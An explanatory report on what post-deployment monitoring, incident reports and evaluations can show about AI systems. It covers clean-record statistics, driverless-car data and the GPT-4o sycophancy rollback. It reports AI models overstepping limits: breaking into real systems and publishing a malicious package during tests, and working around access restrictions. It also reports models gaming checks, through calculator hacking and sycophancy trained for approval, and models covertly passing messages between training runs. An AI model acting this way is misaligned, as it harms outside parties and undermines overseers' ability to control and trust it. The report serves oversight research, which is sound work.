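# What Post-Deployment Monitoring and Incident Reporting Can Establish for AI Oversight

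## What monitoring, incident reports and evaluations are evidence of

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring or observing an AI system once it is in use. Incident reporting means collecting accounts of things that went wrong from the company that runs the system, its users or other people it affected. Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. Companies, regulators and the public learn most of what they know about how AI systems behave from these three practices. Other industries have used similar practices for decades. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which continues to track a medicine's effects across the population after it reaches the market.

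Monitoring, incident reports and evaluations are easy to confuse as evidence. A month without complaints does not establish how often a system fails, and a dangerous skill that testers find in a laboratory may never have appeared in actual use.

### The basic terms

Suppose an airline puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bookings and refunds. If staff read a random sample of 200 conversations every week and compare the answers with the airline's rules, they are monitoring the chatbot. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any kind of measurement made once a system is in even partial operation, so measurements made during a trial on a single route would count.

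An anomaly is any observation that differs from what people expected of the system, before anyone has judged its cause or seriousness. If an airline's chatbot promises twice as many refunds this week as last, the increase is an anomaly. The chatbot may have developed a fault, or a storm may have cancelled many flights.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke a limit set for it. For example, an airline's chatbot invents a refund rule, and a passenger who relies on it to buy a ticket loses the money. Official definitions differ on whether there has to be harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires it: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is only a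 "hazard". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a goal) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. This definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside. If the airline's chatbot switched off the logging of its own conversations without further consequences, that could be a control incident, but for the OECD it would be a hazard at most. The agencies also exclude actions that an attacker induced, for instance with hidden instructions in a message, because the agent was then following the attacker's instructions.

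A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an airline's chatbot drafts a reply containing an invented refund rule, and an employee deletes it before it goes out. Nobody has lost anything, but the airline has learned that only one person's attention kept the false rule from reaching a passenger.

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. Testers might ask the model behind the chatbot for a convincing fraudulent email in the airline's name, then rephrase the request, supply tools and try again until they are fairly sure they have seen its best. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted, such as how often the chatbot makes up a rule in ordinary conversations. One can be high while the other is low. A model may write excellent fraudulent emails on request and never produce one otherwise, and even a weak model may often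 invent refund rules, because that takes no skill.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

An overseer may want to establish that an event happened, what caused it, how often such events happen, that they do not happen, or what the system can do. Monitoring, incident reports and evaluations each support some of these claims well and others hardly at all.

| Claim | Monitoring | Incident reports | Capability evaluations |
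|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | Strong, if the records survive and someone looked in the right place | Strong, once someone has confirmed the report | Weak: a test result is an event in a test |
| It happens this often | The best source, if the amount of use and the share of events caught are known | Poor: the unreported events are missing, and usually the amount of use too | A rate under test conditions only |
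| This caused it | Gives the sequence of events | Gives a first hypothesis | Useful when testers rerun the event with one thing changed |
| It does not happen | Can put an upper limit on the rate, never zero | Very weak: perhaps nobody noticed, or nobody reported | Weak: an untested situation may bring it out |
| It could do this | Gives a minimum: it did at least this much | Gives the same minimum | The main source, though a failure may be the tester's |

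A case from 2026 involves all five. In September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

There is no doubt that the break-ins happened. Anthropic had step-by-step transcripts of each run. In one run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then installed.

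It is much harder to say how often such things happen. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and ended with four incidents and seven runs, or one run in nearly 70 million. Neither figure means much as a rate, because the denominator should be the exposure, the runs in which the event could have occurred. Those are runs with an open connection and an instruction to attack something. Most of the 481 million did not meet these conditions, since an initial filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected only 9.2 million.

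Anthropic's statement that it found no other cases of similar or worse severity also rests on the larger search. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, so the statement's reliability depends on the filter and on Claude's review. Some caution is warranted because the first search missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident, which dated from January. The missed transcripts came to light in August, while staff were assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator.

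The account of the cause also changed. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September its researchers had altered the evidence and rerun the models from points within the transcripts. They had come to think that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

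The break-ins establish a minimum for what the models could do, which includes registering an account under a disposable email address, publishing a malicious package and using leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Anthropic then measured propensity in a simulated version of the scenario. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These rates come from a single scenario designed to elicit the behaviour, so they don't predict how often it would occur in an ordinary office. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

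### Why tests before release leave a gap

Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks. It had never tested its models with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

Evaluations may not show how a model will behave in public use, partly because testers choose the questions, the tools and the length of the session, and the public then uses the model in other ways. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside a test.

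A second difficulty, which would remain even if the test setting were perfect, is that most current AI systems give varying outputs to the same input, so one correct answer does not guarantee another. If the airline's chatbot invents a rule in one conversation out of 5,000, a test of 500 conversations will most likely show nothing wrong, but a million conversations with passengers will contain about 200 invented rules.

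People also use AI systems in ways that nobody anticipated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, the wording of requests, the tools people connect and the other software around them. A developer therefore cannot list the capabilities just once, and most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Stein and Dunlop add the case of two interacting AI systems that neither developer could have tested together.

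*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's governor that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent all serious harm, so governments need a system for reporting harm that occurs in practice. This is a good reason to add reporting to pre-release tests but a poor reason to drop the tests, because monitoring can find a dangerous ability only after the system has used it on somebody.

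### "Deployed" includes use inside the company

Deployment includes a developer's internal use of its own models. When an engineer at an AI company asks an unreleased model to repair the company's code, the company can monitor that model like any other. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects to "exclusively", because a model that is on sale to the public may also be training its successor or maintaining the developer's infrastructure. The objection seems right for monitoring, where what matters is the access a system has and the work it does, regardless of who else can buy it.

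Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper describe models that companies run internally with fewer safeguards than the public versions and with permissions that no customer gets, such as starting a training run. Some of these models are built to comply with any request. Outsiders see very little of this, because faults in an internal model don't lead to the complaints, press stories and academic papers that follow faults in a public chatbot. They are recorded in a log file that the company may or may not read.

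A model's actions can reach the real world even during evaluation, before it is doing work for anyone. The definition from NIST, NSA and CISA covers development, evaluation and use. It needs to be that broad because many of the best-documented incidents of 2026 began in testing or internal use, including the Anthropic break-ins and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, added milder cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

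OpenAI had published six reports of its own in September, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Several covered incidents during training. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which models used an internal software repository as a message board, exchanging requests and answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate. Customers could not have reported this incident because it happened during training.

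Later that month, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, in internal testing and in the real world. The report is evidence that such events happen, but it is almost no evidence of how often. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, and some of the tests were deliberate efforts to make the models misbehave. Companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of problematic runs produces a large count.

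Incidents from internal testing may be prominent in good part because they are easier to find. A company keeps full transcripts of its own tests and is entitled to read them, while its customers' conversations are private and far more numerous. The prominence of internal cases therefore doesn't show that most incidents occur in testing.

It is unsettled how far the law covers a company's internal use of its own AI systems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the European Union's position as an open question. Kwon and Casper lean towards the view that the Act covers internal use, because it applies to systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use", except those that serve only scientific research. They find that the California and New York laws on advanced AI explicitly mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

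### Where the law starts from

Evidence changes little unless someone is required to act on it. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is paired with standard corrective actions. A corrective action is a change that a provider makes, or an authority orders, to remove a risk found in use. The changes an authority can order depend heavily on how the product reached the market.

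When a product needs approval before sale, the company submits its evidence and waits for permission. In the United States, for example, a company needs FDA clearance before it can sell software that checks brain scans for strokes. The regulator can then judge anomalies against its file on how the product should perform, and it can withdraw its permission.

Under self-certification, the authorities set requirements and the manufacturer declares that its product meets them. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the EU AI Act provides a similar route for most systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The regulator acts afterwards, and generally has to show that the product fails a requirement or is unsafe. One product can fall under both arrangements. A driverless taxi in California, for example, is a self-certified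 vehicle whose operator also needs state permits to carry passengers.

Developers can release general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, without a regulator's approval, though they may have to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. An authority that wants a model off the market therefore has no licence to cancel, and must find another legal power or persuade the developer to withdraw it.

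Restriction, withdrawal and recall recur under all these arrangements. A restriction keeps a system available but limits who may use it, where or for what. For example, the airline's chatbot may still answer questions about bookings but no longer discuss refunds. A withdrawal stops further supply or cancels the supplier's approval to operate. If supply of the chatbot stopped, its maker would sell it to no new airlines, but airlines that already had it could keep using it. A recall deals with systems that users already have, which may be repaired, returned, disabled or removed from service. A recall of a modern car, for example, may require only a software update, without a trip to the garage.

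For AI models, the difference between withdrawal and recall depends on where the model runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can end both new sales and existing use by closing access. If people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer can stop offering the file but cannot get the copies back.

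## How much a clean record proves

Operators usually cite the absence of known failures as evidence that a system is safe. A clean record does put an upper limit on how often a failure happens. That limit is lower the more chances the failure had to happen and the more likely someone was to notice it.

### The rule of three

Suppose an airline's chatbot has the same probability p of inventing a refund rule in every conversation, independently of what happens in the others. The probability that it invents no rule is then 1 − p in one conversation and (1 − p)^n in n conversations.

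If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

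If staff read 200 conversations and find no invented rule, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. Bringing it down to 1 in 5,000 takes 15,000 clean conversations.

The 95% describes the reliability of the method. Someone who uses the rule many times will set the bound below the true rate in at most about one case in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that this particular chatbot fails less than 1.5% of the time, because that probability also depends on what else people know about the chatbot. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower, or zero.

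A single failure changes the bound less than one might expect. At 95% confidence, one failure in n uses raises it from 3/n to 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. With a clean record, the bound at 99% confidence is 4.6/n, so moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the bound about as much as one failure does.

### Sessions that nobody inspected

The rule assumes that someone checked every use and would have recognised every failure. Most operators inspect only a sample, and their monitors miss some of the failures in it. A failure then enters the record only if it falls in an inspected session and the monitor catches it, so n has to shrink accordingly:

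upper bound ≈ 3 / (sessions × share inspected × detection rate)

Suppose an operator inspects a random 1% of 10 million sessions with a monitor that detects 60% of failures, and finds none. This is equivalent to fully checking 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 60,000 sessions, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the 10 million sessions would contain 500 failures. About five would fall in the inspected sample, and the monitor would catch three of them on average, but it would catch none 5% of the time. About 500 unseen failures therefore remain possible. Applying the simple rule to all 10 million sessions would have given a bound of 1 in 3.3 million, which is 167 times too low.

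Raising the detection rate to 90% would improve the bound to 1 in 30,000, while inspecting 10% of sessions would improve it to 1 in 200,000. The detection rate is also less certain than the share of sessions inspected, because an operator chooses that share but has to estimate the detection rate. The estimate is usually based on known kinds of failure, and the monitor may catch a much smaller share of unknown ones.

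OpenAI researchers have made a clean-record claim about ChatGPT without assuming a detection rate for single events. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 sampled responses from GPT-5.4 for types of misaligned behaviour that were not already on their list, and found none. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that at most ten such types existed. A type with a true rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten types at least this common, the chance of missing one or more is at most 5%.

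With perfect detection, the rule of three would have given a bound of 1 in 233,000. The more cautious assumption makes the bound nearly seven times weaker, which seems reasonable, since no audit catches every isolated case. Even so, a type of misbehaviour just under the threshold could occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses. There is also little evidence for the assumption. The researchers had shown that the audit would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The bound also does not cover business customers, conversations with file attachments or users who had not agreed to share their data, because the sample left them out.

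### Detecting a change

Overseers often want to know whether a new version fails more often than the old one. Finding out usually takes far more data than bounding a failure rate from a clean record, because the analyst has to distinguish a real difference from random variation in both failure counts.

Suppose the old version fails 5 times per million sessions and the new one 10 times. The team wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none (a two-sided 5% test). It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). A standard approximation for the number of sessions needed from each version is

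n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2 × (√p₁ − √p₂)²]

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% test and 0.84 to the 80% power. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a count scatters by about the same amount whether the count is large or small. With p₁ = 0.000005 and p₂ = 0.00001, n comes to about 4.6 million sessions per version, which would contain about 23 failures of the old version and 46 of the new one.

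That figure assumes that the team inspects every session perfectly. With a 1% sample and a 60% detection rate, each version would need more than 750 million sessions. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 5 failures per million sessions versus 6, takes about 86 million sessions per version even with perfect inspection. For common failures, 4,600 sessions are enough to distinguish 5 per thousand from 10 per thousand. A monitoring team can therefore learn more about a change from frequent minor faults than from rare serious ones, provided the two rise and fall together.

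These sample sizes also assume that the team looks at the data only once, at the end. In practice, people look every week and stop when they see a significant difference. If the two versions are identical, a 5% test gives a false alarm 5% of the time with one look, about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 19% with ten. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each. For five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Another is a sequential test, which allows a look after every session. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a running score of how much more probable the data are under the higher rate than under the lower one. For rates of 10 and 5 per million, the score starts at 1, each failure doubles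 it, and every 139,000 sessions halve it. If the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real doubling, it raises the alarm when the score reaches 16 and accepts the lower rate when the score falls to about 0.21. Four failures in quick succession are enough for the alarm, and about 310,000 sessions without a failure are enough to accept the lower rate. On average the test reaches a verdict after roughly a million sessions, compared with about 1.8 million for a test of fixed length with the same error rates. (Both need fewer than 4.6 million because they treat the old version's rate as known and look only for an increase.)

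Clean records have the same weakness. If a company restarts its count after every failure and then publishes its longest clean run, the 3/n bound on the failure rate no longer holds, because the company chose the run based on its result.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented test of this arithmetic, because some operators publish their mileage and the police keep records of human crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock compared a driverless fleet with human drivers in the United States, where crashes were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

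Other questions about the fleet's safety are harder to answer. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would be expected. Showing with 80% power that its death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles. Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

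Google's project became Waymo, which by June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same cities, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, and number expected of humans | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
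| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3, against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183, against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80, against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. They do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it rests on three crashes. Waymo could reach firm conclusions on injuries with far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's example required because the difference is about 80%, rather than the 20% they supposed. The difference has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes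 was already 80% lower.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the benchmark for crashes with any injury because an estimated 32% of them go unreported. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

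The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The latter reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. To get these figures, the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reports companies had filed with the federal regulator and judge which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They could do this only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody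 can calculate a meaningful crash rate for those companies without that mileage.

One objection is that the average driver is too easy a comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. Compared with recent car models only, Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower. A report by Open Plans and Hunter College, announced in Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, used professional drivers as the benchmark. According to Gothamist, the report put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles, although the researchers also cite discrepancies in the city's crash data.

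That result is weak. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, traces a third of the case to one crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killed a person in one of them and pushed that car into a stationary, empty Waymo. This implies that the case rests on only three crashes, which are compatible with a true ratio anywhere between 0.3 and 4.4. Combined with Waymo's own figures, a ratio of 1.5 would mean that New York's professional drivers have serious crashes at a twentieth of the average driver's rate or less, which suggests that the two data sets count different things. City Journal accepts that professionals may be slightly safer on some kinds of injury, but argues that Waymo still does better when the statistics are comparable.

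Waymo and its critics agree that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and Waymo does not publish a separate one for that reason. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a significant result will take a billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's total is now close to their figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's record includes the San Francisco crash.

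### Where the arithmetic fails

All these formulas assume that past uses are a fair sample of future ones, and most also assume that uses are independent of one another. Both assumptions are often false for AI systems.

Copies of one model share the same flaws, so their failures come in clusters. Suppose a chatbot serves 50 airlines, and whether it invents refund rules depends entirely on how each airline words its policy page. Ten million clean conversations then amount to only 50 independent trials. The bound is therefore on the share of airlines, and up to about 6% of them could have a page that triggers the fault. The next airline to sign up might see it in thousands of conversations on the first day. Robotaxis also share weak points, such as their dependence on mobile networks. An outage could affect every car in a city at once, and a failure rate per mile measured on normal days does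 little to predict that.

A record also describes only the versions that produced it, so it may not hold after an update. Williams and colleagues measured how often four successive ChatGPT models, released within about seven months, produced hateful content. They found rates per 100,000 responses of 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Using the GPT-5 rate to predict that of GPT-5.1 would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about three. Waymo's comparison pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its results are therefore an average over versions, and Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each new one.

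Use also changes while the model stays the same. In the median category that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions in that period. Driverless cars encounter new conditions as they expand to new places. Most of Waymo's miles come from places with fairly good driving weather, and The New Republic reports that the company suspended service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road.

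*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that for some requests a model gives a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. A random audit would almost never include one of those answers, but an attacker can choose a request and send it repeatedly. By the rule of three, if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

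A clean record is least informative about behaviour that only a rare trigger would set off. Suppose an AI agent might misuse an administrator's password if it found one. If it has found one in only 20 of 10 million sessions, only those 20 sessions count as evidence, and an agent with a clean record could still misuse up to 14% of the passwords it finds. If it has never found one, the 10 million sessions put no upper limit on that rate. More sessions of the same kind would not help, but a test that places passwords where the agent will find them would.

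### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some researchers try to overcome the limits of these sample sizes by measuring more than whether a failure occurred. A model's answers to the same question can vary, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the share of attempts in which a question produces a dangerous answer, which they call the question's elicitation probability. They estimate it by asking the question many times or, with less computation, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

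Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to the size of the deployment. From 1,000 questions, for instance, they can forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

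They tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, the average error was larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are rough, but developers can use them to anticipate a failure that has not yet appeared in any test, which they cannot do with the rule of three. The experiments also showed that total risk can be high even when no single question reliably produces the behaviour, because many small probabilities add up.

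The method addresses scale but not the other problems. It assumes that deployment questions come from the same source as test questions and that attackers do not adapt. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, while popular models answer billions of questions a day.

Later methods mostly estimate the probability of one specified event. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering, which lets it estimate the probability of harm for a given request with 5% of the usual number of samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) works in stages. It generates random prompts, keeps the ones with the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts with even more extreme responses, and multiplies the proportions kept. If each stage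 keeps a tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. On the related task of collecting realistic examples of a rare behaviour, *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method beat the simple approach of sampling until the behaviour appears and then training the model on those samples.

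Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of artificial prompts. They take conversations with an existing model, delete its last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release. Across three releases the forecasts tracked the real rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for calculator hacking, forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 responses when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which may be fixable. For very rare failures, the limit is again the sample size. A failure that occurs once in 10 million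 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards, but this would help only if old conversations contain whatever triggers the new failure.

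## Setting up monitoring and knowing what it misses

A clean record proves more when the operator inspects more sessions and its monitor detects a larger share of failures. Operators largely settle both when they set up their monitoring, by deciding which behaviour to look for, which records to keep, how many of those to inspect, who reviews the sessions the monitor flags as suspicious, and what triggers action. The early choices limit the later ones, because operators can inspect only the records they keep.

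### Current practice

Few of these choices have a standard answer. In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues collected what practitioners find difficult. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. More than 250 people took part in total. They also gathered 87 papers, starting with a few and following citations and participants' suggestions. Reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring and listed the problems in each.

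| Category | What it measures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | No agreed baselines or thresholds; few reliable answers to check outputs against; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered over many machines; hidden costs such as human labour |
| Human factors | The quality of outputs and how people interact with the system | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour |
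| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour by the system itself is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service; complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people; little view of open-weight models |

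Some problems affect every category. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, poor information sharing between organisations, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Commercial pressure also discourages monitoring, since customers may not want to pay for it and companies have little incentive to publish their own failures.

The report records what practitioners find difficult, not how often monitoring fails. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in 2025, described below, was a failure in this area.

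### Which behaviour to look for

A monitor needs a description of the behaviour precise enough that two reviewers will usually agree on whether a session contains it. "Bad refund advice" is too vague. "States a refund condition that does not appear on the airline's policy page" is much better, and a program can check most cases of it.

Behaviours that show up in a single reply are the easiest to describe in this way. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures look like ordinary work, arise from several components together and develop over time. An attacker may divide a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. An agent may save a false statement to its memory in one session and treat it as an established fact in another. A monitor that checks one reply at a time can pass every reply in both cases,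 so they recommend judging the whole interaction. Their paper is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common such failures are. Checking whole sessions also takes more work, because there is more to read and more room for disagreement. An operator could reasonably run a quick check on every reply and a slower one on a sample of complete sessions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

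Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The warnings came from experienced staff, who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process either. OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over the staff's vague impression, and later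 called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, even if its advice is bad. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

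It is harder to say how much weight the testers' doubts deserved at the time, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If this happened often, blocking every launch that made testers uneasy would have stopped many good updates.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday and spent the next two days watching early use and user feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring worked this quickly because the change was widespread and users could see it. A fault in one conversation in 100,000 would hardly have stood out in a weekend's feedback.

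OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test results look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

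### Which records exist and who holds them

The text of the conversation may be enough to review a chatbot, but reviewers of an agent also need the actions it took, their results, the time of each step, the instructions in force and the version of the model. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a rise in failures began with an update. Kasneci and Kasneci would add the evidence the agent used for each action and the rule that permitted it. Even when all these records exist, they can be hard to assemble, because an agent that works across several computers leaves part of its record on each.

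No single party holds all the relevant information. The airline's chatbot may involve a developer that trained the model, a software company that built the chatbot, the airline that deployed it and the passenger who uses it.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its servers and the model's replies, if it may keep them; how it trained the model | What the application does with a reply; whether a passenger lost money |
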